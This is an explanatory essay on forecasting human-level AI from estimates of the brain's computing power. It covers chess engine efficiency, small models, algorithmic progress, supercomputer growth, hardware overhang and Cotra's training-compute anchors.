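Chess is the best case for measuring how much better programs can save, because ratings put people and machines on one scale. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second in 1997, according to Coding Horror's *Chess*, a programmer's blog post, while its earliest forerunner had managed 50,000 in 1985. Moravec's rating of 3 million MIPS therefore allows

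3 × 10^12 instructions per second ÷ 2 × 10^8 positions per second = 15,000 instructions per position.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess, had 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth as much. Moravec took this as support for his estimate because he guessed that Kasparov applied a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tests how much of Deep Blue's power a better program would have needed. A hardware overhang exists when the hardware for a task is available before the software. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and slowed-down copies of itself and older programs. To imitate a slower computer, he reduced the number of positions Stockfish could examine in a game. He then used old benchmarks to convert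 these position counts into MIPS.

At 68 MIPS, Stockfish still played at a rating of 2,850, about Kasparov's level. An ordinary 1994 desktop computer with a 486 processor ran at 70 MIPS. Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, put the program's rating at about 3,000 on a typical personal computer of 1997, when IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov.

Moravec's method gives a very different answer with this program. If playing chess like Kasparov takes 68 MIPS, and Kasparov used a thirtieth of his brainpower, his whole brain had about 2,000 MIPS. Moravec assigned 1,000 MIPS to a single retina, so the brain would have no more computing power than two retinas. Keeping the figure of 100 million MIPS for the brain would instead mean that Kasparov applied only one part in 1.5 million of it to chess. Deep Blue's victory therefore doesn't support any particular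 estimate of the brain's computing power, because the result of a chess match can be made to agree with any estimate by choosing a suitable fraction.

Hippke did not run Stockfish on a 1994 computer, and he left the program's memory unchanged, which may overstate how well a very old machine would play. He put the error in his MIPS figures at perhaps 20 per cent and certainly less than 50 per cent, which is small compared with the gap. His standard may be stricter than Moravec's, because Deep Blue won only one short match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that the win does not prove a higher rating than Kasparov's, and dates the first machine rating above the best human's to 2006.

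Dividing 3 million MIPS by 68 gives a saving of about 44,000-fold, but better algorithms account for only part of it. Deep Blue did most of its work on special chips, and Moravec counted the instructions a general-purpose computer would need to imitate them. When Hippke compared programs on ordinary processors, he found a saving of a hundredfold to a thousandfold, or about ten years of hardware progress. The saving was smaller on the slowest machines, where he expected little further improvement because "you can't do very much" with any program.

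He also tested Leela Chess Zero, whose neural network learned chess by playing. It needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s processor, and he thought some old machines might be unable to run such a network at all. Weak hardware was therefore a greater handicap for the program with the more general method of learning. Stockfish only plays chess, a game that suits computers and that Moravec called a strange problem for a human brain. It shows that engineers can enormously reduce the computing power needed for one narrow skill once they understand it, but the reduction might be much smaller for perception.

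### A 1989 network with modern methods

A network that recognises handwritten digits offers a rare chance to separate the effects of better methods from those of greater scale. Yann LeCun and his colleagues published it in 1989, after training it with backpropagation on 7,291 small images of digits from postal codes. It had only 9,760 parameters. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it to see how much 33 years of later knowledge could improve it. Training took about 90 seconds on his laptop, whereas the original had taken three days on a workstation.

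The original images were probably lost, so Karpathy made a substitute from a later collection. His rebuilt network made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original. He then added newer methods one after another.

| Version of the network | Mistakes on 2,007 images |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt as in 1989 | 82 |
| With a newer measure of error during training | 87 |
| Also with a newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 72 |
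| Also with slightly shifted copies of the images | 43 |
| Also with random units switched off in training, and a simpler type of unit | 32 |
| Also with about seven times as many original images | 24 |

Better methods alone removed about 60 per cent of the mistakes. The improved network took no longer to read a digit but almost four times as long to train, which would have meant nearly 12 days in 1989. Training on more images without the new methods cut the mistakes from 82 to 54. After that Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A small version of a newer type of vision network could not match the old design, and several famous inventions since 1989 help mainly in much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

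This is good evidence for the hardware explanation, at least for learning systems. The 1989 design was close to a modern one, and its builders lacked data and computing power more than ideas. But the experiment covered only one skill, and it measured accuracy at a fixed network size, so it doesn't show how much smaller a modern network could be and still match the old accuracy.

### Small models of 2025 and 2026

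The Tiny Recursive Model looks like stronger evidence that small machines can reason. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Her work won the paper award in a competition built on these puzzles, according to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

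The model is a two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. In each cycle, it updates the notes six times and then revises the answer. It runs three cycles per round, for up to 16 rounds. Repetition lets a small network perform a long calculation without storing separate parameters for each step.

The model solved 44.6 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8 and 1.3 per cent. Grok 4, the largest model in the comparison, scored 66.7 and 16.0 per cent. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced the separate notes and answer with a single state and gained 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2.

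A network with few parameters can still need a lot of computation. If the network uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per cell, running it once on a 30 by 30 grid takes about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP. One attempt at a puzzle can run the network 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 times, which takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP. Jolicoeur-Martineau also had the model attempt 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with changed colours or rotated grids, and took the most common answer. That brings the total to about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per answer. On Moravec's estimate, a human brain does that much computation in 40 seconds, while a 1 MIPS computer would need more than a century.

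*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a released version of the model solved 40 per cent of the puzzles with voting and 29.25 per cent with a single attempt. The model reached most of its accuracy after the first step of recursion, so the later revisions added little after training.

They also found that the model depends on each puzzle's identifier, for which it learns a set of numbers. When they replaced the identifiers with a blank or random one and left the grids unchanged, the model solved no puzzles. They suggest that the model uses the identifier to retrieve a stored procedure for that puzzle. If so, it is hard to see how the model could take up a new puzzle without further training, whereas a person can look at the examples and begin.

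The model does not transfer its ability to other kinds of puzzle either. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind, and the design that did best at Sudoku, solving 87.4 per cent of the puzzles, solved no mazes. A larger network did worse at Sudoku, apparently because it memorised the 1,000 training puzzles. Small size helped here because the task was narrow and the data scarce. The successors that Glass and colleagues survey are also nearly all puzzle solvers. ARC-AGI puzzles differ a good deal from one another, so solving them takes broader ability than playing chess, but that ability is still far too narrow to refute the brain-scale requirement.

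#### The densing law

Language models, which learn by predicting text, cover a much wider range of tasks. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly smaller ones are catching up with larger ones. They define a model's capability density as

effective parameters ÷ actual parameters,

where the effective number is how many parameters a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same test scores. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

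Across 29 models with openly available parameters, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly twelvefold a year. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters released in February 2024 matched or beat one with 7 billion released in September 2023. The tests covered general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, so the gains are not limited to one skill. Tsinghua University, where several of the researchers work, credits improvements in model design, training algorithms and data.

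Density can also rise without better algorithms. The formula assumes that the reference model was trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If a developer trains a small model on ten trillion, the extra training compute will raise its score and therefore its measured density. Xiao and colleagues warn that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models.

The trend can't last long. If models kept shrinking twelvefold a year, one with 7 billion parameters would be down to about 28,000 parameters in five years, about three times the size of the 1989 digit reader.

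Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that better algorithms have not reduced the number of parameters a model needs to store facts. A model can't deduce the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store it, and earlier experiments suggest that networks store about two to four bits of fact per parameter. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. Larger models answered more of them correctly, but among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size. If the densing law applied to facts, the share of correct answers would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

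This limit concerns memory more than speed. In models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, Li found that the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number used per word. Such a model can store many facts while doing little calculation. It could also look facts up, as people do. Better algorithms may therefore reduce the computation needed to run a model's skills, such as reasoning, even if they can't reduce the space that facts take up.

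### Yearly rates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Estimates of it usually measure training compute, so they don't directly show how much computing power a finished system needs to run. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown estimated in 2020 that the compute needed to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

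Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied more than 200 language models and found much faster progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, quote this result as a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 2.83-fold a year, although 22,000-fold over eleven years is only about 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill, another critic they cite, argued in 2025 that the total may be about ten times too high, because the best algorithms also tended to get the most compute.

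To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested together reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding generous estimates from other research for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the total to 76-fold. At small scale, therefore, they could account for less than a hundredth of the 22,000-fold gain.

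The rest seems to depend on scale. The most important change was from the LSTM, the standard network for language in the mid-2010s, to the transformer, the design of nearly all large language models since. To reach an easy target for predicting text, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. By the researchers' fitted curve, moving from the easy target to the hard one multiplied the transformer's compute by about 27, so it must have multiplied the LSTM's by

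27 × 29 / 7.9 ≈ 100.

The transformer's advantage nearly doubled with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. If this trend continued to the scale of 2023 training runs, the transformer would provide about a 350-fold gain in efficiency, and the total gain would be 3,360-fold. A change in how developers divided compute between larger models and more data also helped more at larger scales.

| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
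|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Language models, Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold to 2.8-fold |
| Language models at the largest scale, Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Language models at small scale, Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Under 100-fold | Under 1.5-fold |
| Parameters for equal test scores, Xiao and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Not comparable | 12-fold |

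The evidence for the larger figures is weaker than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to models that used many thousands of times as much compute, so a small error in the curve would change the result greatly. Other researchers have found that various network designs respond to scale in similar ways. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by only about a factor of seven, which is a fifth of all progress on a logarithmic scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent to it.

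If the finding is right, it considerably strengthens the hardware explanation. A 1 MIPS computer performs about 3 × 10^13 instructions in a year, less than the smallest amount of compute at which Gundlach and colleagues measured any saving. Researchers in 1975 who had the design of a transformer would probably have gained little from it. They might even have rejected it, because an idea that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small experiment. Rapid algorithmic progress on the largest machines therefore does not imply equally rapid progress on small ones.

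However, the result only compares ways of learning to predict text, so it provides little evidence about a program that works on entirely different principles.

### Intelligence on a home computer

Yudkowsky expects the hardware requirement to fall with better understanding, and he argues against treating the brain's computing power as a threshold. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power in different ways, so we can't infer how much power an AI would need from how much a brain uses. He thinks the same is true of the number of operations they perform.

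The comparison is slightly unfair to Moravec, because the amount of calculation per watt depends on the hardware, and people count operations to remove that difference. But Yudkowsky's main point still holds, because the value of an operation depends on the program, as Stockfish shows. His argument doesn't include an estimate of how large the effect is. Better understanding might reduce the requirement to a tenth of B or to a millionth. The measured savings range from less than a hundredfold in small language models to perhaps a thousandfold in chess, but they don't establish how large the savings could be for general intelligence.

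In his 2023 essay, Byrnes gave a 75 per cent chance that a single high-end gaming computer of that year, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed. He assumed that people already knew how to build such an AI and had spent a few years making it efficient. His reason, which he illustrates with the example of a pocket calculator, is that a program can carry out the brain's useful calculations directly without imitating the cells.

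Whether Byrnes's computer has far less computing power than the brain depends on which estimate of the brain one uses. The card performs nearly 10^14 ordinary FLOP/s, which is almost exactly Moravec's figure for B and about a tenth of the amount that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. On Moravec's estimate, then, the computer is brain-scale hardware despite its modest price and size. He and Byrnes disagree much less about hardware than the contrast between a human brain and a gaming computer suggests.

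Byrnes's claim is more radical about memory. The card holds 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less than the 100 million megabytes that Moravec derived from the brain's synapses. Even given Li's findings, the facts a person knows would fit on it. Someone who learned a new fact every ten seconds for 16 hours a day, and forgot none of them in 30 years, would know about 63 million. At a generous 50 bits each, these would fill 3.2 × 10^9 bits. A network storing two bits per parameter would need 1.6 billion parameters to hold them, or about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. This estimate leaves out skills such as recognising faces and moving a hand, which may need far more space, so it doesn't show that everything a person learns would fit on the card.

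A better reply is that the calculator example depends on knowledge we don't have. An engineer can multiply without simulating the calculator's transistors because we know the rules of multiplication exactly. For most of the cortex, nobody can yet write down the calculation a direct program would perform. If Christiano is right to expect that the brain's methods are nearly optimal for some tasks, better algorithms would also save less computing power. Byrnes's 75 per cent is a personal judgement about a program that nobody has written.

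### Running an efficient program and finding one

Even if a small computer could run a generally intelligent program, people might need much larger computers to find it. A 486 in 1994 could have played chess at Kasparov's level by running Stockfish 8, but developing such a program on the same machine would have been much harder, because programmers test changes by having the program play large numbers of games. If each game lasts four hours, 10,000 games take one computer more than four and a half years.

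Karpathy had the same advantage with the digit reader. With the newer methods and the original number of images, the network trained in about five minutes on a laptop, so he could have tried a hundred variations in a working day. In 1989 each trial would have taken nearly 12 days, and a hundred would have taken more than three years. He also knew which methods were worth trying, because other researchers had already tested them on far bigger machines.

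Training adds to the computation needed to discover a better algorithm. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the Tiny Recursive Model for ARC-AGI on four Nvidia H100 chips for about three days. At the chips' theoretical speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s each, this comes to 10^21 FLOP. Even at a tenth of that speed, the total is 10^20 FLOP, about 25 million times the computation used in one attempt at a puzzle. Her paper also lists failed designs, which took computing time too.

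People can sometimes find a far better algorithm without any machine. Around 1805 the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out what is now called the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves. For a million measurements, it needs roughly 50,000 times fewer steps than the obvious method. Gauss could find it with pen and paper because the problem has an exact mathematical definition, and he could prove that his shortcut gave the right answer. AI researchers, by contrast, usually have to build a system and test it. If a future theory defined intelligence as exactly as Gauss's problem, McCarthy's hope for an intelligent program that runs on weak hardware would look much more realistic.

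Without such a theory, researchers will probably find an inefficient program first and improve it afterwards, as Moravec expected when he compared AI with early aircraft. The first generally intelligent machine could need at least as much computing power as a brain, even if later ones need only a small fraction of that.

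## Predicting dates from when hardware matches the brain

If the first generally intelligent machine will need about as much computing power as a brain, the year in which computers reach that power is a natural guess at when the machine will arrive. Calculating the year takes three numbers: the brain's computing power B, the power C of the best computers now, and the time d in which computing power doubles. Computers then match the brain after

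d × log2(B ÷ C),

where the logarithm gives the number of doublings between C and B.

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He based the doubling time, d, on Moore's law. Gordon Moore of Intel noticed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Bostrom applied the law to computing power and considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months. Reaching Moravec's 10^14 takes a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings, and reaching Bostrom's own upper figure of 10^17 takes ten more.

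| Estimate of B | Doublings needed | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 18 months | Dates Bostrom published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | Early 2004 | Early 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | End of 2013 | End of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |

Some of Bostrom's dates are a year or two later than his numbers imply. He doesn't explain the difference, but it is small compared with the other uncertainties.

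Because the formula uses a logarithm, a tenfold error in the brain estimate B moves the date by only 3.3 doublings, or three to five years. The doubling time matters more as the forecast gets longer, and Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. His dates for 10^17 all fall after that year. They also apply to the world's best supercomputers, and he allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had machines as powerful.

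### How Moravec's forecast changed

Moravec described in 2004 how his own forecast had changed since the 1970s. The table adds his 1998 article and a forecast from 2009.

| Forecast made | Estimate of B | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, given as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | About 2000 |
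| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |
| 2009 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | 2029 to 2039 |

The first two dates depended on a large government project that never happened, so their passing is weak evidence about the method. Moravec's revisions between 1988 and 1998 are more informative. He raised B tenfold when he began to scale up from the retina by volume instead of by neuron count, and he assumed a machine at a tenth of the price. Together these changes required a hundred times as much computing power per dollar, which takes nearly seven more doublings. The date barely moved only because new data showed that computing was getting cheaper faster than he had thought, which happened to offset the other changes.

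Moravec expected AI to match people some time after the hardware arrived. In his 1998 article, he predicted home computers as powerful as the brain before 2030. He thought machines would overtake people at the hardest skills, such as moving about and dealing with others, by about 2048, which left roughly twenty years to develop the software.

### The $1,000 condition

Moravec knew that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain within about a decade of 1998. He thought nobody would use them for AI, because a machine costing tens of millions of dollars was more valuable for scientific calculation than for doing "what any human can do". Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he thought would be at about $1,000. He recognised a few exceptions, such as chess, oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where prestige or high returns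 had given AI programs access to the largest computers.

Katja Grace objected in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (2015) that his price was far too low. A $1,000 computer that runs 40 hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, while a human-level AI could earn several hundred times as much. She expected someone to build one by the time the hardware cost about $1 million. Over three years, that comes to $38 an hour if the machine runs continuously, or $160 an hour if it runs 40 hours a week. Raising the price limit a thousandfold brings the date forward by ten doublings, or about 12 years at the rate she assumed.

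Grace's objection is right, and it probably understates the problem. Both limits treat the machine as a replacement for one worker, but a developer can copy a successful program, so the first machine could be worth far more than one worker's wages. Moravec expected large factory computers to do the training, so his $1,000 figure is better understood as a condition for robots to become common than as a condition for AI research.

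### What happened to the hardware

The twice-yearly TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by the Linpack test, which requires solving a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 1.35 × 10^14 FLOP/s on this test in March 2005, according to *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* (2005). By November it had reached 2.8 × 10^14, and TOP500 (2005) reported that no other system had passed 10^14. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* called Blue Gene/L nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, which is correct only if Moravec's figure for the brain is correct.

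The American supercomputer Summit reached 1.22 × 10^17 FLOP/s in June 2018, and its successor Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. LineShine, a Chinese machine, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 × 10^18, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). Both of Bostrom's forecasts for supercomputers were therefore correct. In 2000 he also repeated a more specific forecast, that IBM would have a machine performing more than 10^15 operations per second by around 2005, which was about three years too early.

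Growth has slowed since then. From Bostrom's starting point to November 2005, the speed of the leading machine doubled about every 13 months. It then doubled every 17 months until Summit's debut, and every 23 months from Summit to LineShine. In *2006* (2007), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber estimated that the supercomputers of the day had 1 per cent of the computing power of a human brain and predicted that those of 2031 would equal 10,000 brains. To reach that, computing power would have to double every 15 months. If Blue Gene/L equalled a hundredth of a brain, LineShine equals about 80 brains, whereas steady growth at Schmidhuber's predicted rate would have reached about 600 brains by 2026.

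These speeds also depend heavily on the type of calculation. Bruno Ferreira, in *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*, gives three results for El Capitan, the machine that LineShine displaced:

| Test | Type of work | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP | Equations solved partly with shorter, less precise numbers, as in AI | 1.67 × 10^19 |
| Linpack | Equations solved with 64-bit numbers | 1.74 × 10^18 |
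| HPCG | Calculations that constantly fetch data from memory | 1.74 × 10^16 |

The highest result is nearly a thousand times the lowest, about the same ratio as between Bostrom's and Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, with 2.2 × 10^16, so no listed supercomputer had reached 10^17 on that test by June 2026. HPCG may be the fairer comparison for Bostrom's upper figure, because a program that simulated neurons one by one would have to fetch the strengths of many synapses from memory, and on that basis his forecast for 10^17 has failed so far.

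### What brain-scale hardware costs

Grace calculated that if Moravec was right about the brain's computing power, hardware to match it was already cheaper than human labour in 2015. She converted his estimate of 100 million MIPS into 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using a formula from a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom. One FLOP/s of capacity cost about 10^-13 dollars an hour, so matching the brain cost about $3 an hour. She remarked that if hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

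Sandberg and Bostrom's study also gave much higher figures for simulating a brain in biological detail. Grace estimated that simulations at the study's three main levels of detail would cost about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour at 2015 prices. Brain-scale hardware can therefore look cheap or unaffordable in the same year, depending on the estimate of B.

Consumer graphics cards now come close to Moravec's $1,000 machine. The RTX 4090, the card Byrnes had in mind for a home-computer AI, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. It went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, which is less than $900 in 1997 dollars, not counting the rest of the computer. A dozen cards cost about $19,000 and reach 10^15 FLOP/s. A single Nvidia H100 chip offers about the same speed on the 16-bit numbers common in AI, and cloud companies have rented it out for a few dollars an hour. PC Gamer's *The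 compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated* reports that a shortage of memory chips has affected electronics prices, so buyers in 2026 may pay more.

Moravec's forecast for the 2020s was about right on speed, and his pessimistic revision of 2009 was unnecessary. But the graphics card falls short on memory by a factor of thousands. Moravec and Bostrom had both assumed that memory would keep pace with speed, and Bostrom concluded that speed would be the harder requirement to meet. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* priced enough disks to match the brain's memory at $300 to $3,000, but a processor that has to wait for a disk loses most of its speed.

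AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gives a wide range of dates because every number it uses is uncertain. It sets the price limit for hardware at the cost of employing a person at $100 an hour, or $2.6 million over three years of continuous work. Depending on the figures chosen for the brain, for current prices and for the rate of improvement, hardware within that limit could have matched the brain anywhere from 14 years earlier to 41 years later. AI Impacts gave a 30 per cent chance that this had already happened, 45 per cent that it would happen by 2040 and 25 per cent that it would take longer. The rate of improvement alone accounts for much of the range. The largest estimated gap between current hardware and the brain would take 41 years to close if hardware improved by 16 per cent a year, but about ten at 78 per cent.

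At the RTX 4090's launch price, $2.6 million buys about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, not counting the cost of electricity or of everything that connects the cards. By that standard, even Bostrom's upper figure was affordable by 2022.

### Whether software follows soon

Cheap hardware brings human-level AI only if premise 6 is true and the software is then developed. Bostrom thought a machine could learn as a child does, using cameras, microphones and robot limbs, once engineers had copied the brain's learning rules and its structure at birth. He guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three such rules.

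Bostrom inferred that the cortex starts out as a general-purpose learner, so engineers would need to copy relatively little inborn detail. The structure at birth would be a serious obstacle if every mental ability instead depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, but he argued from experiments that this is unlikely. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. When an injury destroys part of the cortex early in life, other parts can often take over its work. The cortex also has much the same layout in different regions and even in different species.

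The experiments make that inference reasonable, but they show only that the cortex can learn many things, and engineers would need to know how it does so. Bostrom expected neuroscientists to find out by about 2012, because computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982 and better scanners, electrodes and drugs were on the way. The 2012 date fits poorly with his earliest date for AI. A machine with only 10^14 operations per second would need efficient substitutes for groups of a thousand neurons, and he suggested that the necessary knowledge might exist by 2004 to 2008. If neuroscience would not be ready until 2012, the date of AI would depend on software even on his own assumptions.

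Neuroscientists did not supply the brain's learning rules by 2012, and they still can't fully reproduce the behaviour of a fly. Engineers built AlexNet, the great advance of that year, without first finding out how the brain learns. It relied on backpropagation, which Bostrom had considered biologically unrealistic. He was more accurate in expecting that success would depend mostly on a few general learning rules and plenty of data.

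Bostrom revised his expectations as the hardware arrived. In October 2005 he noted that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In a March 2008 postscript he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent, and explained that he had deliberately written of "the case for" it without denying that someone could also make a case against it. Nobody can check his estimate before 2033, and even then a single outcome could neither confirm nor refute it.

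Shulman and Sandberg (2010) stated the delay openly in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They set out the argument of Moravec and others with the premise that software would probably follow within two decades of cheap brain-scale hardware, which leads to human-level AI before 2060, and they examined this premise critically. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, Sandberg wrote that better hardware had brought some amazing improvements, but that better software often seemed to bring larger ones. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

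Sandberg suggested that AI depends on rare insights that have to come one after another. A researcher often can't plan the next experiment until the last one has finished, so 10,000 people working for one year probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten. If he was right, more money or hardware can't shorten the delay much. His comparison is loose, however, because nobody has a scale of intelligence on which a billionfold improvement would be meaningful.

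Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, gave very little weight to the dates when hardware was predicted to match the brain. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle, and all the adjustments for software he had seen in hardware forecasts seemed to be guesses. He noticed that the hardware dates agreed well with surveys of experts, but warned that many of the experts probably knew Moravec's forecasts and may have been influenced by them.

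By 2026, supercomputers had exceeded Moravec's figure for 21 years and Bostrom's upper figure, 10^17 operations per second, for eight. The first period is about as long as the delay in Shulman and Sandberg's premise, and the second is less than half as long. Someone who accepts Bostrom's upper figure can therefore still expect the software to arrive within that delay. Because B is so uncertain, the record so far can hardly refute premise 6.

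### Hardware overhang

A long delay could create a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as enough existing hardware to run many powerful AI systems.

Suppose an AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, and a project can only just afford that much. If the software is ready, the project can run one copy. If the software takes another 15 years and computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the same budget will buy 1,024 times as much computing power, enough for 1,024 copies. Bostrom points out that one AI can receive another's skills directly, so the copies would need no education. The project could instead run fewer copies faster, if the program's work can be divided among many processors.

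Sandberg concluded from this that people who are optimistic about software should expect AI to arrive early, on hardware its makers can barely afford, and to gain influence gradually as more hardware becomes available. Pessimists about software should expect AI to arrive late and spread very suddenly. He thought it was hard to argue consistently that AI will arrive late and spread gradually.

The size of the overhang depends on B as much as on the delay. Judged only by its Linpack speed, LineShine could run about 22,000 minds that each need 10^14 operations per second, but only 22 that each need 10^17.

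Some people have used the idea to argue for developing AI quickly, so that the most capable systems always take up most of the available hardware. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on their book's website. They argue that an AI that needs that much hardware might soon discover much more efficient programs and chips, which would produce a sudden jump anyway. More recently, people have applied the term to a pause in AI development, on the grounds that hardware would keep improving during the pause and developers could catch up very fast afterwards. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar cases in other technologies and found none.

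A common objection is that developers don't leave useful hardware idle. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on building neural networks directly into chips, notes a strong historical trend of people fully using new hardware once it is available. If extra computing power improves even a mediocre AI, developers will buy it long before AI reaches human level, and the first human-level system will already be using most of what they can afford. The 2026 market fits this description, since PC Gamer reports that demand for AI computing exceeds supply.

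The objection is strong against the idea that a thousand machines would sit idle until someone wrote a program for them, but weaker against AI Impacts' definition, which includes hardware that owners could divert from other work. Owners would soon switch to an AI that earned more than the programs their machines were already running.

Training can also create an overhang when no hardware is idle. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP to train an AI over 100 days needs machines that perform about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. When the training ends, those machines can run about 1,200 copies of an AI that needs 10^15 FLOP/s per copy. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point without the numbers. Because training the AI took so much more computing power than running it does, the developer can run many copies from the first day, even if the software came soon after the hardware.

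## Predicting dates from the cost of training a brain-sized model

A computer fast enough to run a mind may still be far too slow to train one. Suppose a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run. A computer of that speed would take 32 years to train it if training requires 10^24 FLOP, and almost a trillion years if training requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer of 2026 on the Linpack test, would need five days for the smaller training run and more than 400 million years for the larger. Predicting from hardware growth when human-level AI will arrive therefore requires an estimate of training compute as well as B.

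In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, derived both totals from facts about the brain. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She then asked when a developer could afford that much, given growing budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms.

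### From brain size to training compute

Cotra's main estimate starts from a neural network that performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time the network needs to process as much as a person takes in during one second. She took 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain, in line with Carlsmith, and multiplied it by ten because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than evolution's.

Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. Existing networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. She thought a network would have to run 0.1 to 10 times a second to keep up with human speech, reading and reactions. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

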